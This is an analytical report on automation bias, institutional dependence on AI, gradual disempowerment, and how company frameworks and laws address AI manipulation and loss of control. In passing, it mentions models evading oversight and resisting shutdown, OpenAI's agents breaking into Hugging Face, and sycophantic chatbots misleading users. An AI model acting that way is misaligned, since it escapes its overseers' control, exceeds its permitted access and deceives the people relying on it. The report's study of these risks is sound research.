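Shaw and Nave, of the Wharton business school, measured errors of commission in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). They gave 359 people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Two-thirds of them could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly set it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting one to others. Participants got 45.8% of the puzzles right without the assistant, 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. Those who consulted it followed its wrong answers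 79.8% of the time. Access to the assistant also raised people's confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half its answers were wrong.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer instead of reasoning for themselves. But participants consulted the assistant on only about half the puzzles, probably the ones they found hardest, so the 79.8% doesn't apply to people who already have a firm view. In a later experiment with 450 people, immediate feedback and small payments for correct answers raised the rate at which participants rejected wrong advice from 20.0% to 42.3%.

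Feedback on whether the advice was right seems to be especially important. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed five questions with an AI that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted the AI that was always right 67% of the time and the one that was always wrong 21%. Without feedback, the AI that was always wrong persuaded participants 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was always right.

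Institutions often get no feedback on whether their decisions were right. A bank never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan, and a benefits office may learn that it wrongly refused a claim only if the claimant appeals.

AI advice can also make staff less likely to say "I don't know", which in an office is often what leads someone to ask for a second opinion. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people, using questions about obscure film details that the AI nearly always got wrong. In the second study, people without AI declined to answer 17% of the questions and got 28% right. Those who could consult the AI declined only 1% and got 10% right, yet their average confidence was 76 out of 100, compared with 30 for those without it. Penalties for wrong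 answers barely changed how often people declined in that study.

### Doctors who see wrong advice

Experts resist wrong advice better than novices, but not reliably. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

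| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The researchers invented the product and chose its error rate, so the results do not show how often a real tool would mislead radiologists.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's normal recommendations, while the other half could consult versions with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Diagnostic scores were 14 points lower in the second group after adjustment. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI, so the trial can't show whether the training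 helped.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a partial remedy in a similar trial with 72 doctors. Doctors who saw a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, along with the chatbot's general accuracy, scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone. Three other AI models supplied the ratings, so this remedy would work less well if those models shared the chatbot's errors.

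AI advice can improve people's average accuracy and still lead them to abandon correct answers. In Chanda, Wies and colleagues' *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors answered dermatology questions before and after seeing an AI's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 correct ones. When a doctor was right and the AI was wrong, doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no source supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought one did. The researchers did not assign the citations at random, so harder questions may explain part of this difference.

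The balance was less favourable in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), where pathologists judged whether tumour cells made up more than a quarter of a sample. In 560 assessments with AI support, they changed their answer to match the AI's 67 times, which corrected 29 errors and introduced 38.

Other evidence suggests that laboratory studies overstate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker automation bias, or none, when experts did tasks from their own work. Many studies that found a strong bias had paid online workers to judge matters in which they had no stake. In a real clinical setting, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no detectable difference between notes by doctors who had a chatbot's report on the patient and notes by doctors who did not. Kahn and colleagues asked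 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point to identify military targets with advice from an algorithm, and compared them with 702 similar members of the public. The cadets' trust matched the algorithm's accuracy more closely. Their training may explain this, although they had volunteered for the study.

Automation bias is common but varies, and much of the variation depends on things an institution controls, such as feedback, workload and penalties for dissent.

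### Skills that fade

A reviewer who has stopped practising may not recognise an error even when she looks for one. Shaw and Nave cite a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, who followed 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find polyps. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of those they did without AI afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could also have contributed.

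Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), a summary for managers of Shaw and Nave's work, warns that such erosion is invisible until someone needs the lost skill. The puzzle experiments were too short to test this. The Polish study offers more direct evidence, but only on one skill in one speciality.

### Drafting and deciding

Use of AI in institutions is now widespread, but figures on use rarely distinguish drafting a document from deciding a case. Torre News' *US federal judges increasingly turn to AI* (2026) reports a Northwestern University survey in which 60% of 112 US federal judges said they used at least one AI tool in their work. The survey sampled 502 judges, so those who replied may not be typical. Jones and colleagues cite research that found about 30% of users' messages to ChatGPT relate to paid work. That figure counts messages rather than firms,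 and neither figure shows how many decisions follow the AI's advice.

The best evidence on drafting comes from Pakistan. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned whether 1,559 judges, about half of the country's trial judges, received an assistant called JudgeGPT. A court district with the median share of judges who had both the tool and training resolved 6.3% more cases a year. Appeals fell slightly, which suggests that quality did not suffer, although some litigants who lose unfairly never appeal. Judges mainly used the tool to clarify legal concepts and help with drafting. The training steered them towards improving text and away from open-ended legal questions, whose answers are harder to verify.

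Other systems come closer to making the decision. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a study of more than 50,000 convictions in Virginia. Software scored each offender's risk of reoffending and recommended alternatives to jail for those at low risk. Judges who relied on the software imposed markedly less jail time, but also appeared to discriminate against Black offenders.

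Armies use AI to help select targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, an American unit of 20 people using the Maven Smart System, which combines data to identify targets, performed as well as a cell of more than 2,000 staff had during the invasion of Iraq. Commanders still make the final decision, but an army that no longer had those 2,000 people could not quickly return to the old method.

Whether an AI system only drafts a decision or in effect makes it also depends on how much thought the person in charge gives to the draft. The public may not demand much review. In two experiments with 7,651 people, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026, *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*) found that participants considered rulings by an algorithm less fair than rulings by a human. Giving a human the final say removed this difference overall, even when the human barely scrutinised the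 algorithm's recommendation. An institution could therefore keep public trust even if its human reviewer never changed the AI's drafts.

### Errors that outsiders caught

In December 2024 the Australian government hired the consultancy Deloitte, for about A$440,000, to review an automated system that penalises jobseekers. Deloitte's report came out in 2025, and Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that did not exist. One was a book attributed to one of Rudge's colleagues, on a subject outside her field. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed the use of GPT-4o, and agreed to refund its final payment. The government department said the recommendations still stood.

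Courts have made similar mistakes. In July 2025 two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out serious errors, including invented quotations. Each judge later told Senator Chuck Grassley that a member of his staff had used AI in drafting the ruling, and that it had gone out before the usual review.

In January 2026 the chief constable of West Midlands Police in England told MPs that Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, had produced a false item in an intelligence report. The item described a football match between West Ham and Maccabi Tel Aviv that never took place. The force had used the report to support banning Maccabi's fans from a match in Birmingham the previous November. After critics of the ban noticed the error, the chief constable at first attributed it to a Google search, not knowing that it came from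 Copilot. By the time of the correction, the Birmingham match had already been played without Maccabi's fans.

In each case the institution's own checks failed, and someone outside with the right knowledge or a strong motive found the error. These errors were easy to confirm, because anyone can check whether a book exists or a football match took place. If an AI system had weighed real evidence badly, outsiders would have had much more trouble proving it, so the known cases probably over-represent errors that are easy to expose.

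### When reliance becomes loss of control

An institution that relies on an AI system loses control when it can no longer notice the system's errors, act on them or do without the system. Dependence alone is not loss of control. A hospital depends on electricity, for example, but its staff notice a power cut at once and can start a generator. By this test, the Australian department, the two courts and the police force all kept control, because they could correct the error once somebody told them about it and could keep working without AI.

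Chin and colleagues argue that control requires three things, which an institution can lose. The first is the ability to set goals. The second is a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. The third is *requisite variety*, a term from cybernetics for having enough different responses to deal with whatever gets in the way. If a benefits office faces 12 kinds of problem that each need a different response, but its staff can carry out only three responses, they can solve at most three kinds.

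An institution can lose control while its results still look good. Staff who once interviewed claimants, visited homes and consulted doctors may end up able only to accept the AI system's recommendation, reject it or run the system again. As long as ordinary claims keep arriving, nobody notices that staff can no longer do the earlier work. The loss becomes apparent only when something unusual happens, such as a new kind of fraud or a change in the law that the system handles badly.

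An institution can test whether it still notices errors by having staff decide a random sample of cases without seeing the advice. If the system is wrong in 1% of cases and staff can recognise every error, a sample of 100 cases has a 63% chance of revealing at least one, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. The test works only while staff still have the skills to judge cases by themselves.

### Gradual disempowerment

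Benefits offices, courts and armies could each become dependent in this way without threatening society as a whole, provided that other institutions could correct them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could weaken all of them together. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
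2. People keep them that way deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also indirectly, because these systems need human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively.
5. Problems spread between systems. A company that grows rich through AI can use its money to change the laws that restrain it.
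6. If these systems drift away from human interests together, people could permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes.

The indirect influence in the second step is the most distinctive part of the argument. Wages make up about 60% of US national output, and a government that relies on taxes from workers has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. That reason would weaken if the government relied on taxes from AI profits instead, even if every citizen could still vote.

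Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the change, because firms that insist on close human oversight would be slower and more expensive than those that don't. They also predict *anticipatory disinvestment*, in which firms and individuals stop building skills they expect AI to take over. Those skills would then disappear before AI could fully replace them, making the replacement harder to refuse.

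AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* raises the objection to arguments of this kind that people already own software far better than they are at many tasks, and it has not generally disempowered them. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier technologies automated narrow tasks and left people free to move to other work, whereas AI may compete with people for nearly all work. This is a forecast about much more capable systems, and in early 2025 they accepted that people still made most economic decisions. A system that can only complete short tasks could take over the benefits office, where each claim is a short task, but it could not replace most human labour.

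Another objection is that people would notice the process and stop it. *Gradual Disempowerment* replies that growth and apparent prosperity could hide the shift, and that firms that profit from AI would lobby against restrictions. Both would make resistance harder, but governments have restricted profitable technologies before. Oil-producing states are a rough historical comparison, because they can also raise money without taxing much labour. Many are poorly accountable to their citizens, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one. The source of a government's income seems to affect its accountability, but strong institutions can resist that effect.

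If every AI system did what its user wanted, people could also use these systems to protect their own influence. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this would not be enough, because a firm with perfectly obedient AI could still lose to a rival that consulted people less. Their argument depends on human judgment slowing firms down without improving decisions enough to make up for the delay, which is not yet generally true.

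Competition is also weaker in the public sector, since a litigant cannot take her case to a faster court, but public institutions have backlogs. Pakistan had 2.26 million pending cases in 2024 and fewer than two judges for every 100,000 people, so its courts have a strong reason to keep any tool that clears cases faster. Once the public were used to shorter waits, the courts would find it difficult to give up the tool, even if judges began to doubt its advice.

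## Tests, company rules and laws aimed at AI influence over people

Most tests of AI influence last only minutes, but an institution can take years to become dependent on an AI system. Developers of the leading models test for some kinds of influence, and governments have begun to restrict a few. Both focus on people who use a model to manipulate others and on users in visible distress.

### Google's threshold for manipulation

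In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework*, which it uses to decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. Under the April 2026 version (Google, 2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings over the course of people's interactions with it, and if this is likely to cause severe harm beyond what would happen without generative AI. Google calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially.

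Google assesses a new frontier model in stages before releasing it:

1. Researchers run early-warning tests based on specific scenarios of harm.
2. They compare the results with an alert threshold, which they set so that it gives warning before a model reaches the critical level.
3. If the model passes the alert threshold, staff and, where needed, outside experts assess how close it is to the critical level.
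4. If it has reached that level, Google adds safeguards and writes a safety case, an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body must approve this before release.

The definition gives no figure for how much beliefs must change or how many people must act. Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve subjective analysis. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, objects that the company still relies on its own judgment with little outside accountability.

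Google DeepMind said its tests would include human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). In one published example, Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro with real people, because manipulation succeeds only if someone changes their mind, which a simulated user cannot show. They measured small actions because causing serious harm would have been unethical, and because small harms to individuals might add up across a society. The conversations were short, so the experiment could not show what happens to someone who consults the same model for months.

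Google also classes manipulation as misuse, in which a threat actor uses the model to cause harm. A separate threshold covers models that might undermine human control, and it depends on a model's ability to understand its situation and evade basic oversight. The chatbot that misled Allan Brooks had no malicious operator and didn't need to evade oversight. Neither threshold is designed for a case like his, however many people were affected.

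### OpenAI's removal of persuasion

OpenAI originally tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. In April 2025 it dropped persuasion, although its recent models had reached "medium" risk in that category, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company will handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

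OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a capability only if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI says that persuasion does not fit these criteria and that many of the problems it raises need solutions across society. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a societal and regulatory issue.

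The last criterion is the hardest for slow influence to meet. If people gradually lost the ability to run their institutions without AI, the harm would not be immediate, and it might remain remediable for years. By the time the harm was clearly irremediable, tracking the capability would help little.

The categories that OpenAI kept mostly concern what a model can do alone. For example, OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as carrying out a long sequence of actions without human direction. It also lists arguments that could show that a misaligned model won't cause severe harm, including that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously and that it lacks ways to act or persist. Both arguments could hold for a stateless chatbot even if its users acted for it and kept the project going.

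OpenAI later brought manipulation back in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with laws in California and the European Union. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It also sets a much lower bar for severe harm, which includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It describes three capability tiers for each of the other risks but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand.

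This preference is reasonable because a test before release cannot show how many people a propagandist will reach. But OpenAI defines manipulation as "strategic distortion of human behavior" and gives influence operations and election interference as examples. A model that flatters millions of people without any strategy doesn't fit this definition well. The tiers for loss of control don't cover it either, because they describe how well a model completes projects, deceives people and evades monitoring.

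In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The immediate concerns were cyberattacks and containment, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes sandboxes and network barriers that keep models off the live internet during training. These measures can stop a model from acting by itself, but people can still act on its answers.

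### What the companies report about their models

Developers publish their test results in system cards, documents that accompany a new model. Kirgis and colleagues report a claim in legal filings that the card for GPT-5 revealed inadequate testing for the behaviour behind the worst cases. In November 2025 OpenAI added tests for signs of delusion, psychosis, mania and emotional dependence to its card for GPT-5.1, according to LLMBase's summary, *OpenAI GPT-5.1 System Card Addendum Expands Mental Health and Emotional Reliance Evaluations* (2025).

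OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports better results than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on six tests for users under 18, including one on emotional reliance. It also reports clear gains on tests of conversations about violence and self-harm in which no single message reveals the danger. OpenAI chose the test examples for their difficulty, so the scores do not measure how often the model fails in ordinary use.

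Anthropic tested how its Claude models respond to users at risk of suicide or self-harm. The table shows how often they responded appropriately.

| Test | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single requests involving clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Longer conversations | 56% | 78% | 86% |

Opus 4.5 failed about ten times as often in longer conversations, but the two tests used different scenarios, and the longer conversations may have been harder for other reasons. Anthropic also reports that the 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 on sycophancy and encouraging delusions.

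Progress has since been uneven. In its card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported some regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm, which it largely fixed by changing the system prompt on claude.ai. People who use these models through another company's app may not get that fix. Anthropic found the later Claude Opus 5 comparable to its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on user wellbeing, though Opus 5's answers were sometimes longer and more detailed than desirable for reducing harm.

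These results are useful for comparing models, but they come from the companies that sell the models. They also measure what a model writes rather than how it affects the reader. A model could give an acceptable answer every time while its user became steadily less willing to decide anything without it.

### Safeguards in the products

OpenAI estimates which users are under 18, encourages them to take breaks during long sessions, and gives parents tools to manage their use. It also trains its model not to engage in romantic role-play with teenagers or present itself to them as a substitute for real relationships. Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, went further in November 2025 and barred minors from open-ended chats.

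OpenAI has a safeguard for users of any age, called safety context, which combines warning signs from different conversations. This could help with a danger that builds up over several days. The company reports testing the model with it in place. But the safeguard works only if the conversations contain recognisable warning signs, and the steps of a harmful plan may contain none.

In the tests that replayed real delusional conversations, longer histories made some replies worse. A product might reduce some harm by automatically starting a new conversation or giving the model less of the old transcript, though neither would change what the user already believes.

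Limiting built-in memory probably has a smaller effect on attachment, since users in the three-week trial felt increasingly understood by chatbots that remembered nothing. Users can also get around the limit by pasting saved notes into a new chat.

Break reminders and age checks need their own trials. A company could randomly turn reminders off for some adults and compare the two groups on how long they use the chatbot, how well they sleep and whether they still consult other people. Counting how many people close the chat when a reminder appears would not be enough, because they might return ten minutes later.

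### What the law restricts

Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and the exploitation of vulnerabilities such as age. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the ban applies only where the practice causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. A regulator would therefore have to link a technique to a serious outcome, which is difficult when the user was already ill or the influence came from hundreds of small exchanges.

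The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats harmful manipulation and loss of control as separate risks. This helps developers assign tests and safeguards, but it can lead them to miss risks that combine the two. A developer might find that a model is too weak to evade control and that its persuasive power has no malicious use, without checking whether persuaded users could make the system hard to correct.

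California's SB 243, enacted in October 2025, regulates companion chatbots more directly. It requires operators to disclose that a chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and to have a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue.

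Telling people they are talking to an AI is unlikely to do much by itself. Attributing a sycophantic reply to an AI did not make it less influential, and Jaswant Singh Chail knew he was talking to a program. A warning that a model may present information selectively did reduce political persuasion, but California's reminder does not have to include that warning.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator published a draft of the country's 2026 rules on human-like AI services that addressed user dependence directly. The draft proposed a reminder after two hours of continuous use and a human takeover when a user expressed suicidal intent. It would also have banned providers from making user dependence a design goal. That ban could still miss sycophancy that arises from training on ratings, because it can develop without anyone intending it.

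The US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies in September 2025 to explain how they measure and limit the effects of companion chatbots on children, but the order did not penalize them. The state attorneys general who sued OpenAI in 2026 are going further by challenging its claims that ChatGPT was safe, though a lawsuit can usually begin only after someone has been harmed.

### Which routes the measures miss

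These measures deal best with harm that is visible in a conversation. They do less about influence that builds up elsewhere.

| Route | What existing measures can catch | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion in one conversation | Changes in belief and small actions, through experiments with people | Influence from a chatbot that nobody told to persuade |
| False beliefs that grow over weeks | Bad replies in long test conversations | Changes in the user between conversations |
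| Text that users save and reuse | Harmful replies within one company's product | Copies on a user's computer or in a competitor's chatbot |
| Plans and hired helpers | Warning signs that recur across a user's conversations | Harmless-looking steps, or steps carried out by different people |
| The same push on millions of users | Strong political bias in a model's answers | A small shared shift in people's decisions |
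| Institutional reliance | Errors in the system's recommendations | Staff who can no longer do the work themselves |

Better tests of the model alone cannot fill the last two gaps, because the change happens in a population or an institution. The model's developer may not know how an office uses it, and the office cannot see what the model is doing in thousands of other offices.

### Studies long enough to detect drift

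A simple calculation shows why slow influence can escape a short test. Suppose one conversation a week moves a person's opinion by *d* points, and a share *k* of the accumulated shift survives until the next week. The shift just after the *n*th conversation is

d × (1 − kⁿ) / (1 − k).

If *d* is 0.2 points on a 100-point scale, no experiment of ordinary size would detect the effect of one conversation. The table shows how the shift grows and roughly how many people each experimental group would need to detect it reliably, assuming opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points.

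| Weekly conversations | Shift if 95% survives | People per group | Shift if 50% survives | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 245,000 | 0.2 | 245,000 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 18,000 | 0.38 | 70,000 |
| 52 | 3.7 | 700 | 0.4 | 61,000 |

The two cases are still hard to tell apart after a month, but after a year the shift in one is about nine times as large as in the other, and an experiment with 700 people in each group could detect the larger shift.

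The 95% figure is plausible. In the contests with expert persuaders, the AI's effect on opinion fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 in about ten months. If the decline was steady, almost 96% of the effect remained from one week to the next. But people may forget faster at first, and later conversations may have less effect than earlier ones. A year-long study would mainly need to measure these two things.

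The trials of repeated use described so far lasted a month or less. A longer trial could randomly assign consenting users to a sycophantic model, a neutral model or no chatbot, and measure their decisions and relationships as well as their opinions. Researchers would have to keep tracking people who quit, because those who found the chatbot unhelpful would probably leave first. Researchers should also contact everyone again several months after the trial to see which effects lasted.

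Other routes need different experiments. To study text that users carry between sessions, researchers could give one model's notes to several other models and measure how much of the first model's behaviour reappears. To study institutions, they could randomly choose offices to work without AI for one day a month and track whether staff become slower or make more errors on those days. Each office would serve as its own comparison, and a steady decline would show that staff were losing skills before an emergency exposed the problem.

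### The case against stricter rules

Stricter rules could take away advice and support that people value. Some Replika users said the app had stopped them from attempting suicide, and they might have had nobody else to talk to at that moment. Heavy restrictions can also make a chatbot unhelpful, as may have happened in Google DeepMind's health experiment. But safeguards don't always have this effect. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.5 refused only 0.075% of harmless requests in its tests on suicide and self-harm.

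Another objection is that restrictions are paternalistic. Adults may choose to spend their evenings with a chatbot, follow its advice or prefer a flattering one, just as they may choose bad friends. Many GPT-4o campaigners made this argument when they demanded that OpenAI stop changing the model. One reply is that the product may have created the preference it now satisfies. But novels, religions and friendships also change what people want, so this reply justifies a restriction only if there is also evidence of harm or evidence that users find it hard to leave.

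Age checks can also restrict adults by mistake. Suppose 10% of users are under 18 and a system classifies 95% of both adults and minors correctly. Out of 1,000 users, it would restrict 95 minors and 45 adults, so about a third of the people restricted would be adults. Those adults might then have to show identification to get the ordinary product back.

The hardest problem is telling manipulation from good argument. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish them by whether the influence appeals to a person's reasoning or bypasses it, but many conversations do both. A chatbot that urges a smoker to quit might give accurate figures for lung cancer and then ask him to imagine his daughter's wedding without him.

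A rule against emotional techniques could forbid that conversation, while a rule based on harmful outcomes would allow it. Banning false statements would not be enough, because a sycophantic chatbot can mislead people with carefully chosen facts. Automatic enforcement would make many mistakes, since the AI that searched for manipulative techniques in Google DeepMind's study was often wrong on difficult examples. A government that can define manipulation could also use the definition against arguments it dislikes.

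These objections are much weaker against a law that only requires companies to measure AI influence. Such a law could require large AI companies to follow a random sample of consenting users for a year and let outside researchers publish the results. Users would keep their access to advice, and regulators would not have to decide which arguments are legitimate. The main drawback would be less privacy, because researchers would need to link people's conversations over time and learn what they did afterwards.
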